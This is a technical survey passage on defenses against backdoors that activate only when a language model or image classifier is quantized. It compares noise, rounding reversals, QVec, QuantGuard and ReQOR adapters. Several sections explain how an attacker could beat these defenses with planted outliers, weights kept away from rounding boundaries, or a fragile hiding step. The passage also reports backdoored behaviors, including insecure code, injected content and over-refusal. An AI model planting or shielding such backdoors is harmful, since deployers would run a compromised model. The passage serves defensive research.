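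Yang and colleagues judge the same noise insufficient on StarCoder-1B, the insecure-code case. That seems too harsh for the 8-bit version. Its share of code without flaws rose from 2.7% to 48.4%, nearly matching the tampered model's 49% at full precision. Under FP4 and NF4, the noise recovered most of the loss but fell 10 and 16 points short, respectively. For a small language model, a noise level of 0.001 is a reasonable starting point, but behavioral tests are still needed to determine whether it is enough.

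Based on the crossing formula, a defender could scale the noise to the local step size, σ = c·s, with one constant c for the whole model. None of these studies tested this. On an even grid, the noise would change a fraction of about 0.80c of the stored values in every block, regardless of the block's largest weight or the bit width. With c at 0.25, that is 20%, and the typical rounding error would grow by about a third. This scaling would remove the arbitrary differences between blocks, but the defender would still have to choose c without seeing the attack. It could also backfire in a block with an outlier, where s would be large and the noise would be too.

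### An attacker who expects noise

The unpredictability of the noise gives the defender only a small advantage. Although the attacker can't know which weights will cross a quantization boundary, they can predict very accurately how many will, and can test the attack beforehand with noise of their own.

An attacker can counter the noise by keeping the published weights away from the quantization boundaries. Under NF4, with cells 0.0070 wide and a σ of 0.001, a margin of two standard deviations on each side would hold the chance of crossing either boundary to about 2%. It would leave 43% of the cell for hiding the misbehavior, which may be enough. Under LLM.int8(), the same noise is wider than the cell, so no such margin exists. Attackers should therefore find it harder to protect a backdoor against noise in 8-bit models than in 4-bit ones, which helps defenders who have enough memory to run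 8-bit models.

Planted outliers also make noise less effective. When its block contains the outlier of 7.0 from the introduction, the weight of 0.34 lies 0.16 from its boundary, so noise with a σ of 0.01 will never move it across. The attack from *Widening the Gap* survives noise largely intact.

The rebound that Ma and colleagues observed suggests that an attacker could deliberately make the hiding step fragile, so that noise destroys it and exposes the backdoor. The defense would then activate the misbehavior it was supposed to remove, possibly in the full-precision model as well.

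No one has measured how well noise works against an attacker who plans for it. The published success rates come from attacks designed without this defense in mind. Yang and colleagues built an adaptive attack, but it targeted their own method, and they report no results for it against noise. Adding noise was publicly proposed in 2021, and it is among the first defenses a careful attacker would try to beat.

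## Changing the direction in which weights are rounded

Noise changes the stored values of some weights, but the defender can't choose which ones. Other defenses select specific weights and round them to the second-nearest grid value instead of the nearest, so that 0.34 becomes 0.4 rather than 0.3.

Reversing the direction in which weights are rounded breaks the exact match that the rounding-cell attack relies on, because each reversal replaces one of the attacker's stored values with a neighboring value. If the step sizes stay the same, the compressed model still stores one integer per weight, so its file format, size and speed don't change.

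### What a reversal costs

Reversing the rounding of a weight makes that weight less accurate. If its rounding error has size |e|, the new error is s − |e|, and the squared error grows by

$$(s-|e|)^2 - e^2 = s\,(s-2|e|).$$

Reversing the direction in which a weight is rounded adds little error if the weight is near a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1, the error for a weight of 0.34 grows from 0.04 to 0.06, while the error for 0.31 grows from 0.01 to 0.09. If the step is s and weights are spread uniformly between rounding boundaries, reversing a randomly chosen share p of them adds ps²/2 to the average squared error, but reversing the share with the largest errors adds only p²s²/2. Ordinary rounding has an average squared error of s²/12, so reversing a random 10% of the weights raises it by 60%, and reversing the 10% with the largest errors raises it by 6%.

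These averages don't determine how much rounding harms the model, because a layer adds up many weighted inputs and the errors can cancel or accumulate. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) illustrates this with two small groups of weights from an image network, where every weight in a group receives the same input. In one group, the errors are large but sum to zero, so the output is exactly right. In the other, each error is only a tenth of a step, but all have the same sign, so they add up to 0.9 of a step and the output is off by 0.9 of a step times the input.

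Blind reversals can destroy this kind of cancellation. Take the unit with weights of 0.34 and 0.26 again, and give it two different pairs of inputs:

| Weights | Output for inputs 1 and 1 | Output for inputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision: 0.34, 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Nearest values: 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| First weight reversed: 0.4, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both weights reversed: 0.4, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

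Suppose ordinary inputs look like the first pair, and the backdoor needs the output for the second pair to be 0. Reversing the rounding direction of one weight disturbs the backdoor but also distorts the ordinary output. Reversing both disturbs the backdoor more and leaves the ordinary output unchanged, even though each weight is less accurate. A good defense therefore has to choose its reversals jointly, using some knowledge of ordinary inputs. Reversals also risk overcorrecting, as in this example, where the output for the second pair overshoots its benign value of 0.08.

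### Rounding at random

The simplest alternative to nearest rounding is randomized rounding, also called stochastic rounding. If ℓ is the grid value just below the weight w, the quantizer rounds up with probability

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{w-\ell}{s}$$

and down otherwise. A weight of 0.34 lies 0.04 above 0.3, so it becomes 0.4 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6. The average of many draws is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34, the published value.

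Stochastic rounding should favor the benign behavior. In the unit with a thousand weights of 0.34, about 400 round up to 0.4 and the rest round down to 0.3. The sum averages 340, the same as before rounding, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

Randomized rounding is closely related to the noise defense. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses the fact that adding uniform noise between −s/2 and s/2 to a weight, where s is the step size, and then rounding to the nearest value gives the same probabilities as randomized rounding. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29s, so it scales with each block's step size, and the defender doesn't have to choose σ.

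If weights are uniformly distributed within quantization cells of width s, stochastic rounding reverses the rounding direction of a quarter of them on average and doubles the mean squared error from s²/12 to s²/6. With the average cell widths for Qwen2.5-3B, the typical error would rise from 0.0020 to 0.0029 under NF4 and from 0.0002 to 0.0003 under LLM.int8(). Stochastic rounding therefore perturbs the weights more than Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.001 does at 4 bits, but much less at 8 bits.

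No published study appears to have tested randomized rounding as a defense against compression-triggered backdoors. Yang and colleagues say it is outside the scope of their work. *ReRound* (2026) uses it, but for accuracy. It randomly rounds patches of a language model's weights and trains a second network to reconstruct the originals. The reconstruction helps decide whether to round a weight near a midpoint to the nearest value or the opposite one. Because the second network learns from the suspect model's own weights, there is no particular reason to expect the resulting rounding to remove a backdoor.

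Randomized rounding requires the same precautions as adding noise and is likely to do more damage at 4 bits than at 8.

### EFRAP and image classifiers

The first defense to learn its reversals from data came from Li and colleagues in 2024. They call it EFRAP, for error-guided flipped rounding with activation preservation, and built it for image classifiers. It starts from a slightly different way of writing the quantizer:

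$$\hat{w} = s\,\bigl(\lfloor w/s \rfloor + R\bigr), \qquad R \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and R determines whether to add one step. For 0.34, rounding down gives 3, and nearest rounding sets R to 0. EFRAP learns a new R for every weight by balancing two goals.

The error-guided goal pulls R toward the opposite of the nearest-rounding choice, prioritizing weights with large rounding errors. Li and colleagues reason that the attacker encodes the backdoor in the rounding errors, and that a large error can encode more of it than a small one.

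The other goal, activation preservation, holds the layer's output steady on clean data. If x is a layer's input, W its original weights and Ŵ its quantized weights, it keeps

$$\lVert Wx - \hat{W}x \rVert^2$$

small. In the two-weight unit, this term would object to reversing only the first weight when the inputs are equal, but not to reversing both.

A layer with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible rounding patterns, too many to search directly for the best one. Activation preservation comes from an earlier accuracy method by Nagel and colleagues, which avoids this search by replacing each R with an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The method improves these numbers by gradient descent and pushes them toward 0 or 1 so that every weight ends with a definite rounding direction.

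EFRAP needs clean images equal to about 1% of the training data, or about 500 images for CIFAR-10. The images don't need labels because the method compares layer outputs with those of the suspect original model rather than comparing predictions with correct answers.

The preservation goal matters most at 4 bits, where reversing the largest rounding errors without it sometimes ruined accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest this is because some parts of the network, such as early layers that detect simple visual features, serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. The much wider steps at 4 bits probably contribute too, since each reversal moves a weight further.

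Li and colleagues report that EFRAP, with both goals included, mitigated the backdoors across six attack settings and resisted the adaptive attacks they considered. They tested it on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNette, which has higher-resolution images.

Another group, Yang and colleagues, later got more mixed results when they tested EFRAP on five classifiers, each with two attacks and at two bit widths. Without a defense, the attack success rate was above 90% in every case. EFRAP reduced it to below 7% in 17 of the 20 cases, but only to 24%, 39% and 47% in the other three. In the 39% case, a 4-bit MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet, EFRAP also lowered clean accuracy from 32.6% to 19.5%.

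The defense sometimes improves accuracy. In a 4-bit MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with Hong and colleagues' attack, it raised clean accuracy from 67.9% to 85.1% and cut attack success from 97.9% to 1.5%. The accuracy gain is plausible because Nagel and colleagues originally devised activation preservation to make quantized models more accurate.

### QuantGuard and FlipGuard on language models

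Seo and colleagues consider EFRAP unsuited to language models because small deviations can accumulate over an answer. Unlike an image classifier, which processes a picture once, a language model feeds each token it writes back in as input.

Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, carried the idea over to language models with a method called QuantGuard. It attaches an adjustable rounding control to the weights and optimizes three things together by gradient descent:

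- a reversal term, guided by rounding error as in EFRAP;
- a consistency term, which keeps the model's output distribution (the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens) close to what it was;
- a distance term, which keeps the weights close to their original values.

QuantGuard adjusts the full-precision weights before quantization and leaves the quantizer's code unchanged. To make a weight of 0.34 round up instead of down, a defender would raise it just past 0.35, and the ordinary quantizer would then store 0.4. This is convenient for anyone who uses a standard library and doesn't want to maintain a modified version.

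Zheng and colleagues tested QuantGuard on six language models quantized with LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, against three attacks: insecure code, content injection and over-refusal. They report that it reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model. In one test, 94.3% of code completions had no security flaws, and in another, a planted keyword appeared in 0.2% of answers.

Seo and colleagues tested QuantGuard on four small models against nine combinations of attack and behavior, averaging each result over the quantized formats. They gave it 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the same number as in the original study. On three of the models, every combination succeeded less than 4% of the time. On Gemma-2-2B-it, eight of the nine also stayed below 4%, but one jailbreak still succeeded 63% of the time, down from 92% without a defense. MMLU scores ranged from 0.3 points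 below to 1.4 points above those of the undefended quantized models.

A defender who doesn't know the attack can use QuantGuard without modification, because the method doesn't use attack success to choose its settings. However, its iterative optimization needs gradients through the model, which take far more memory and time than rounding each weight once. Users also still need to run behavioral tests after the treatment, because the Gemma jailbreak survived it and the MMLU score, which barely changed, didn't reveal this.

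FlipGuard, another 2026 method by the same researchers, avoids the optimization. It modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors and, according to Seo and colleagues, needs no gradients. They ran it with its parameter k at 15%, one of the settings from the original study. If k is the share of weights whose rounding FlipGuard reverses, the cutoff on an evenly spaced grid would be an error of 0.425 steps. The weight 0.34, with an error of 0.4 steps, would fall just below that cutoff, and the average squared rounding error would grow by about 14%.

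The method that needs less compute was less effective against the attacks. Its worst result per model ranged from 19% to 33% across the four models, and MMLU fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. FlipGuard also uses feedback from attacks to choose its configuration, so a deployer without that feedback has to assume that a fixed k will work, as Seo and colleagues did.

### QVec: subtracting the quantization shift

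QVec, the defense by Yang and colleagues, doesn't mention rounding directions in its basic rule. It measures how quantization moves the weights, takes a step the opposite way, and quantizes again:

$$\delta = Q(W)-W, \qquad W' = W-\alpha\delta, \qquad \tilde{W}=Q(W').$$

Yang and colleagues interpret δ as a "task vector", a change in the weights that changes the model's behavior. Subtracting some of it should remove some of the bad behavior. With α = 0.3, the weight in the running example becomes 0.34 − 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.34) = 0.352, which is above the rounding boundary of 0.35, so the quantizer stores 0.4 instead of 0.3.

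On a fixed, even grid the whole method reduces to reversing the largest rounding errors. Write the rounding error as e = w − Q(w). Then

$$w' = w+\alpha e = Q(w)+(1+\alpha)e.$$

QVec stretches every rounding error by a factor of 1 + α while the boundary stays half a step from the stored value. The stored value changes when

$$(1+\alpha)|e| > \frac{s}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad |e| > \frac{s}{2(1+\alpha)}.$$

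For a step of 0.1 and an α of 0.3, the cutoff is 0.0385. The weight 0.34, with an error of 0.04, is above it, and 0.33, with an error of 0.03, is below. If positions are uniform, |e| is uniform between 0 and s/2, so the share of weights that change is

$$1-\frac{1}{1+\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} = \frac{0.3}{1.3} \approx 23\%.$$

The average squared error rises by about 32%. An α of roughly 0.18 would reverse the rounding direction of the 15% of weights with the largest errors. This holds for α below 2. Above 2, weights with the largest errors can round to a value two steps away instead of the neighboring one.

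The equivalence depends on the grid staying the same when the quantizer runs again. This is true for a simple quantizer that scales each block by its largest weight. That weight lands exactly on a grid value, so its shift is zero, and with α below 1 no other weight can become larger than it. The same reasoning mostly applies to uneven grids such as NF4, because each boundary is still halfway between two stored values, but the cutoff depends on the gap between those values.

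Quantizers that search for a scale may choose a new grid after the weights change. If the step grew from 0.1 to 0.102, the boundary above the third grid value would move to 0.357. The adjusted weight of 0.352 would then round down to 0.306, and its rounding direction would not be reversed. GPTQ also complicates the defense because it passes errors between weights. A defender should therefore keep the scales from the initial quantization where the software allows it, and do the subtraction at 32-bit precision, as with noise.

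When Yang and colleagues shuffled the shift within each layer, the best α rose from between 0.2 and 0.4 to about 0.8. They conclude that the direction of the correction matters. This arithmetic suggests another reading, because both versions of the shift seem to have worked best when they changed about a fifth or a quarter of the stored values. A shuffled shift of size m carries a uniformly placed weight over a boundary with probability m/s. The average size is αs/4, so the shuffled shift changes α/4 of the weights, which is 20% at an α of 0.8. The original shift changes 17% to 29% at an α of 0.2 to 0.4.

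The direction still affects the error, since the scrambled version would add about 64% to the average squared error, twice as much as the original shift at 0.3. These figures assume an evenly spaced grid with one step size, so they are only a rough guide to a real layer.

Yang and colleagues also tried correcting only some of Gemma-2B's 18 blocks of layers. Attack success dropped sharply at an α of about 0.4 when they corrected only the first six or the middle six. It fell gradually when they corrected only the last six, for which they raised α as far as 4. Correcting fewer layers might preserve more of the model's abilities, but they report only attack success for this experiment.

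### QVec's results on language models

For content injection and over-refusal, Yang and colleagues used Gemma-2B. The table gives each rate after quantization, before and after the treatment, in percent.

| Behavior and format | Attack success, untreated | Attack success, QVec | MMLU, untreated | MMLU, QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection, LLM.int8() | 92.9 | 0.07 | 39.3 | 38.2 |
| Content injection, FP4 | 80.4 | 0.07 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
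| Content injection, NF4 | 89.3 | 0.07 | 38.9 | 31.9 |
| Over-refusal, LLM.int8() | 25.9 | 3.4 | 39.1 | 36.1 |
| Over-refusal, FP4 | 60.7 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Over-refusal, NF4 | 39.5 | 6.9 | 38.8 | 39.6 |

QVec removed content injection almost completely in all three formats. The planted name appeared in 0.07% of answers, the same rate as at full precision. Over-refusal fell a lot but stayed above its full-precision level of 1.6% to 2.7%.

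The defense was less successful against content injection in NF4 than the attack figure suggests, because MMLU fell from 38.9 to 31.9, a loss of half the model's margin over random guessing. Yang and colleagues describe MMLU as preserved in this experiment, which is fair for the other two formats but not for NF4.

On StarCoder-1B, QVec made the quantized models produce secure code more often than the tampered models did at full precision. Under LLM.int8(), the share of completions without security flaws rose from 2.7% to 77%, compared with 49% at full precision. It reached 90% under FP4 and 88.8% under NF4, compared with 76.8% and 79.7% at full precision. HumanEval scores fell from 13.7% to 11.3% under LLM.int8() and from 13.9% to 10.6% under NF4, but barely changed under FP4.

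Overshooting could explain the unusually safe code. In the unit with a thousand weights of 0.34, QVec reverses the rounding of every weight, so the sum rises from 300 to 400, past the benign value of 340. If the attacker's hiding step trained the model toward safe-looking code, a correction that goes beyond the original weights in the same direction might exaggerate that training. Overshooting would also help explain the lost MMLU points. QVec would have changed none of the thousand weights if they had all been 0.33.

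### Choosing α without attack samples

Yang and colleagues present QVec as needing no trigger samples, and their threat model gives the defender no knowledge of the trigger or of the attacker's goal. The published procedure asks for more than that:

1. Quantize the original and compute the shift δ.
2. For each α in a list of candidates, compute the adjusted weights and quantize them.
3. Keep the candidates for which both the adjusted full-precision model and its quantized version retain at least a share τ of their former accuracy. For the classifiers, Yang and colleagues tried a τ of 95% and of 98%.
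4. Among those, pick the α with the lowest attack success rate.
5. If no candidate passed, set α to 0.

Step 4 requires attack samples. According to the accompanying text, defenders should measure attack success if they have such samples, but the algorithm includes no rule for those who have none. They can still compute δ, but they cannot choose α with the algorithm as written. The procedure also quantizes once for each candidate α, so the advertised single pass covers only the estimate of the shift.

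Step 5 can leave a user unprotected, because an α of 0 returns the original quantized model with its backdoor intact. This happened with a 4-bit ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet when τ was 98%, and the untreated backdoor worked about 97% of the time. In that case the defense has failed, and the deployer needs another method or another model.

A fixed α requires no attack samples. Seo and colleagues set it to 0.3 for every model, a value from the original study, and QVec kept all nine attack combinations below 7% on all four models. But MMLU fell by 4.9 to 11.4 points compared with the undefended quantized versions. The treated models retained between 76% and 91% of their scores on average, so this α would typically have failed step 3 with a τ of 95%.

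The NF4 content-injection result above retained only 82%, and two of the over-refusal results retained 92% and 90%. Yang and colleagues name MMLU as the accuracy measure for language models, so they must have applied a looser limit to those models than to the classifiers, or no limit.

A defender without attack samples could take the largest α that passes a preset utility limit, then run the behavioral tests. This is a reasonable substitute for step 4, but neither group reports how well it would have worked.

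### Outliers and attackers who expect reversals

Reversing a rounding decision helps only if the neighboring grid value is a reasonable substitute for the weight. A planted outlier prevents this by spreading the grid values apart. When the block contains the weight of 7.0, they are 1.0 apart, so a weight of 0.34 can become only 0 or 1.0. QVec at 0.3 moves it to 0.442, which still rounds to 0. Randomized rounding would average to 0.34, but the typical error would be about 0.47, which is larger than the weight.

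QVec and QuantGuard do little to stop the outlier attack from *Widening the Gap*. Seo and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 68.2% without a defense, 65.6% with QVec and 69.4% with QuantGuard.

Yang and colleagues had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion by testing QVec against their own outlier attack. On Gemma-2B, their adaptive attacker planted a brand name in 89.7% of answers, and QVec reduced this to 0.33% while MMLU fell only from 36.7 to 36.1. On an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, QVec reduced attack success from 91.9% to 8.0%. But the adaptive attack had already lowered that classifier's clean accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, and few people would deploy such a model. Yang and colleagues' attack also added outliers to an existing backdoor, whereas the one in *Widening the Gap* uses them to erase the weights that suppress the misbehavior. Seo and colleagues' result is therefore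 better evidence of what a capable attacker can do.

QVec has another weakness that its adaptive test didn't cover. Its effect on a fixed grid is completely predictable, because weights with errors below the cutoff keep their stored values. At an α of 0.3, these are the weights in the inner 77% of every rounding cell. An attacker who kept all the published weights in that region would have less room to hide the misbehavior, but QVec would leave the quantized model unchanged.

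A defender can check for this with little computation by counting how many stored values the treatment changed. On a clean model with an α of 0.3, the share should be near 23%. If it is close to zero, the treatment did nothing, and someone may have arranged the weights to cause that. The reversals in EFRAP and QuantGuard are harder to predict because they depend on the defender's data. Randomized rounding has no protected region, because any weight that isn't exactly on a grid value has some chance of being rounded the other way.

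## Correcting the quantized model's internal outputs

Noise and rounding reversals change the values the quantizer stores, but a defender can also keep those values and correct the outputs computed from them. At each step inside the network, the defense compares the quantized model's output with what the original, unquantized model would have produced from the same input, and adjusts it to be closer to the original's. As in EFRAP, the original model used as the reference is itself suspect.

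This repair works only if the original model is benign, because it restores whatever the original does. Seo and colleagues found one exception, an attacked Gemma-2-2B-it that complied with 66.67% of harmful requests at full precision. After repair, its 8-bit version still complied with about 71%. An ordinary backdoor that works at every precision would also survive the repair. Defenders should therefore test the original first. They can't use this approach if they have only a quantized file.

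### Matching activations in image classifiers

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), the group behind EFRAP, tried this on image classifiers in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*. They first looked for the neurons that a backdoor depends on by deleting neurons one at a time from an attacked ResNet-18 and measuring how much each deletion weakened the backdoor. Quantization noticeably shifted the outputs, or activations, of the most important neuron but hardly changed those of the least important one. The shift was largest on images with the trigger but also appeared on ordinary images, so a defender can correct it without knowing the trigger.

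Layer-wise activation correction relies entirely on preserving activations, which is one part of EFRAP's defense. It adjusts each layer's weights until the quantized layer reproduces the original layer's output, taking up to 10,000 gradient steps per layer. The corrected layer is still an ordinary quantized layer, so the model file doesn't grow.

The defender needs about 5% of the training images (2,500 for CIFAR-10), but not their labels. Some of the images may contain the trigger. In one test, including triggered images made the correction faster and more stable, because the backdoor has a larger effect on the activations for those images.

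A defender usually has no triggered images, so Li and colleagues approximate their effect. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the mean μ̂ and variance σ̂² of the activations seen during training. The attacker trained on triggered images too, so these stored values carry a trace of them. Before correcting a layer, the method nudges its input x to bring the batch's own mean μ and variance σ² closer to the stored ones:

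$$\min_{x}\ \sum_i \lVert \mu_i(x)-\hat\mu_i\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_i^2(x)-\hat\sigma_i^2\rVert^2.$$

A limit of 0.001 on the change to any input value keeps the images distinct from each other. This step mostly makes results more consistent between runs. On an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack success rate was 2.18% (±1.77 points between runs) with correction alone and 1.64% (±0.22 points) with the full method.

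On ResNet-18, the method reduced attack success from more than 96% to at most 2.1% in all 12 combinations of dataset, attack and bit width. Clean accuracy rose in every case, by 0.6 to 8.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same share of clean images barely weakened the attack by Ma and colleagues, which still succeeded 98.97% of the time on 8-bit CIFAR-10. The backdoored model already labels clean images correctly, so training on those labels changes it little.

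Li and colleagues suggested that quantizers that already match layer outputs are probably immune to the attacks of the time. This now looks optimistic as a general rule, because the later outlier attack works against GPTQ, which also tries to preserve each layer's output. Language models generally lack batch normalization, so the approximation step can't be used on them.

### How ReQOR repairs a language model

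ReQOR applies the same idea to language models, but without gradient training. It works on linear modules, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. For each module, it corrects the difference described earlier between the original and quantized outputs on the same input. This difference excludes drift from preceding modules, but little drift can build up if every module's own error is small.

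1. Quantize the original. Run the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts, let it write up to 16 tokens for each, and record every input x that reaches each module.
2. Feed each recorded input to both versions of the module, and subtract the quantized output f_Q(x) from the full-precision output f_F(x) to get the difference c(x).
3. Stack a module's differences as the rows of a matrix C and apply singular value decomposition, C = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the module's output, sorted by how much of the differences lies along each.
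4. Keep the first r columns as a matrix B. Seo and colleagues used either 32 directions or all the directions that appeared, which they call full-span repair.
5. Restore the original computation along those directions:

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x) = f_Q(x) + c(x)\,BB^{\top}.$$

Calculating c(x) at run time would require the original module. But if W and Ŵ are the original and quantized weights and E = W − Ŵ is the rounding error, a module without a bias has c(x) = xE. (A bias is a constant added to the output.) The defender can therefore compute K = EB once and store it:

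$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x) = f_Q(x) + (xK)B^{\top}.$$

If quantization also changes the bias from b to b̂, the bracket gains a constant term, (b − b̂)B. The small matrices K and B form an adapter of the kind people use for fine-tuning. The deployed model needs only this adapter and the quantized weights.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a module with two inputs and two outputs, and a step size of 0.1.

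| | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.34 | 0.294 |
| Output 2 | 0.33 | 0.308 |

All four weights round to 0.3. Suppose the ordinary prompts produce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output differences are then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0.03\\ -0.006 & 0.008 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are perpendicular, so their lengths and directions give the decomposition. The first row has length 0.05 and points along (0.8, 0.6), and the second has length 0.01 and points along (−0.6, 0.8). The main direction accounts for 0.0025 of the total squared difference of 0.0026, or 96%.

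With r = 1, B is the column (0.8, 0.6), and K is 0.05 for the first input and 0 for the second. For a new input of (1, 1), the original module outputs (0.634, 0.638) and the quantized module outputs (0.6, 0.6). The adapter adds 0.05 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.04, 0.03), which gives (0.64, 0.63). This one direction reduces the error from 0.051 to 0.01, and a second direction would remove the remaining error.

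The adapter has to stay separate from the quantized weights. Merging the two would restore the first column of the table to 0.34 and 0.33, and quantizing again would round both back to 0.3.

Because ReQOR's correction isn't limited to values on the quantizer's grid, it can also repair the damage from planted outliers. If an outlier forces a weight of 0.34 to round to 0, the adapter can add back the missing 0.34. With full-span repair, the outlier attack's average success rate fell from 68.17% to 0.33%.

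### Which directions matter

Seo and colleagues tested whether it matters which 32 directions the adapter restores. They tried the strongest 32, a random 32 and the weakest 32, all from the directions that appeared on ordinary prompts. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4.

| Attacked model and behavior | No repair | Strongest 32 | Random 32 | Weakest 32 |
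|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, content injection | 76.4 | 0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal | 17.8 | 0 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak | 88.9 | 0 | 85.4 | 86.2 |

The modules had 675 to 845 such directions on average, so restoring fewer than 5% of them was enough. The strongest directions contain the most error by definition, so it isn't surprising that restoring them helps most. As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't prove that the backdoor occupies a special set of directions.

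A second test compared ReQOR's directions with the strongest patterns in the rounding error E, which don't take the inputs into account. With one direction per module, ReQOR reduced attack success to 0% in all nine combinations of model and format, while the raw-error pattern left it at 30% on average and 76% at worst. The gap shrank quickly as the adapters grew, with the raw-error version leaving attack success at 2.2% at rank 4 and 0.7% at rank 32. Almost any correction of the rounding error seems to suppress these backdoors if it is large enough, but ReQOR needs fewer directions.

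Those three cases were fairly easy. In an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct attacked to refuse harmless requests, full-span repair reduced refusals only from 54.67% to 30.67%, although the original model refused none. After the same attack on the 4-bit formats, repair brought refusals below 3%. The 8-bit result may be worse because LLM.int8() also rounds most of the inputs to each module, while ReQOR's formulas account only for rounded weights. *Low-Rank Correction for Quantized LLMs* (2024) corrects for rounded inputs by adding matrices that act on the unrounded inputs, but it was designed to improve accuracy rather than remove backdoors.

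### Choosing the prompts and the inputs

The inputs in step 1 come from the quantized model. Seo and colleagues compared these with inputs from the original model, using one direction per module across the same nine combinations. In teacher forcing, the model reads a fixed reply instead of writing its own.

| How the inputs were collected | Quantized model: average (worst) | Original model: average (worst) |
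|---|---|---|
| Model writes a reply | 0% (0%) | 2.37% (12.67%) |
| Teacher forcing | 0.07% (0.67%) | 1.71% (6.67%) |
| Prompt only | 0.07% (0.67%) | 0.30% (2.00%) |

The original model was the worst source when each model wrote its own reply. This makes sense because a misbehaving model soon writes different text from a benign one, so its modules receive inputs that the original's modules never would. The choice of source hardly mattered when both models only read the same prompt.

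The subject of the prompts matters little if the repair has enough directions. Seo and colleagues tried general instructions, everyday conversations, math problems and programming tasks. In the three easy cases, every set reduced attack success to 0%. In two harder ones, rank-32 repair depended more on the prompts:

| Attacked model and behavior | General instructions | Conversations | Math | Programming |
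|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, content injection | 1.11% | 1.78% | 2.00% | 5.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak | 5.56% | 4.67% | 10.22% | 10.89% |

Full-span repair left at most 1.7% with any of the four calibration sets. Someone who can use only a small adapter should calibrate on general prompts or conversations, even if the model will mainly write code.

### Ordinary low-rank error correction

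Engineers originally added small corrections to quantized models to recover accuracy. Each correction is a low-rank matrix G, the product of two narrow matrices, so it takes little space. In *LQER*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built G from the strongest patterns in the rounding error E, which makes ‖E − G‖² as small as possible but treats all inputs as equally important. On a 3-bit OPT-1.3B, a small language model, this method needed a rank of about 600 to approach full-precision quality. When they first scaled the error by the typical size of each input, a rank of about 64 was enough.

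*ASER* (2024) gives a likely reason. In a layer of LLaMA3-8B, the output error was concentrated in a few strong directions, while the weight error was spread more widely. Researchers continue to develop these corrections to improve accuracy, for example in *SERQ* (2026).

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *QERA*, derived the best correction of rank r for the output error, ‖XE − XG‖², where the rows of X are the n recorded inputs. With R = XᵀX/n, it is

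$$G = R^{-1/2}\,\bigl(R^{1/2}E\bigr)_r,$$

where the subscript means keeping only the r strongest patterns.

ReQOR's correction is G = EBBᵀ, and the two formulas often give the same matrix. ReQOR takes its directions B from C = XE, which has the same main output directions as R^{1/2}E because both sets are the eigenvectors of EᵀRE. Keeping the r strongest patterns of R^{1/2}E therefore gives R^{1/2}EBBᵀ, and multiplying by R^{−1/2} leaves EBBᵀ. The two methods give the same correction if the module has no bias, both use the same inputs and rank, and R is invertible, which requires the recorded inputs to vary in every direction.

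In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, the inputs from fifty short prompts spanned only 29.2% of the available dimensions on average. In that case, QERA adds a small constant to make R invertible, while ReQOR never inverts R. EoRA, another 2024 method, corrects errors only for inputs within the observed span. ReQOR also corrects errors for inputs outside that span if the errors fall along the chosen output directions.

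One test compared the methods at rank 1 on an 8-bit Gemma-2-2B with a jailbreak backdoor. The figures are attack success rates.

| Method | Inputs from the original, fixed text | Inputs from the quantized model, fixed text | Inputs from the quantized model, own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| QERA, exact | 6.67% | 1.33% | 0% |
| QERA, approximate | 44.67% | 43.33% | 42.67% |
| EoRA | 20.00% | 13.33% | 8.00% |
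| ReQOR | 6.67% | 0.67% | 0% |

With 150 test prompts, the gap between 1.33% and 0.67% is one prompt. ReQOR's main practical contribution over exact QERA is therefore its use of the quantized model's own inputs, which help QERA just as much. Approximate QERA ignores correlations between inputs to reduce computation, and its results here were considerably worse. LQER's scaling makes a similar simplification, and a version of it was much less effective than ReQOR in the wider tests.

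### Memory and speed

A rank-r adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) parameters to a module with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. Across the four models and three formats, the quantized models averaged 2.81 GiB on their own, 2.90 GiB with a rank-32 adapter, and 4.90 GiB with full-span repair.

The original models took 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would take about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits, the precision publishers usually use for releases. Full-span repair with 50 prompts therefore saves no memory over running the originals at 16 bits, and someone with enough memory for the repair could skip quantization.

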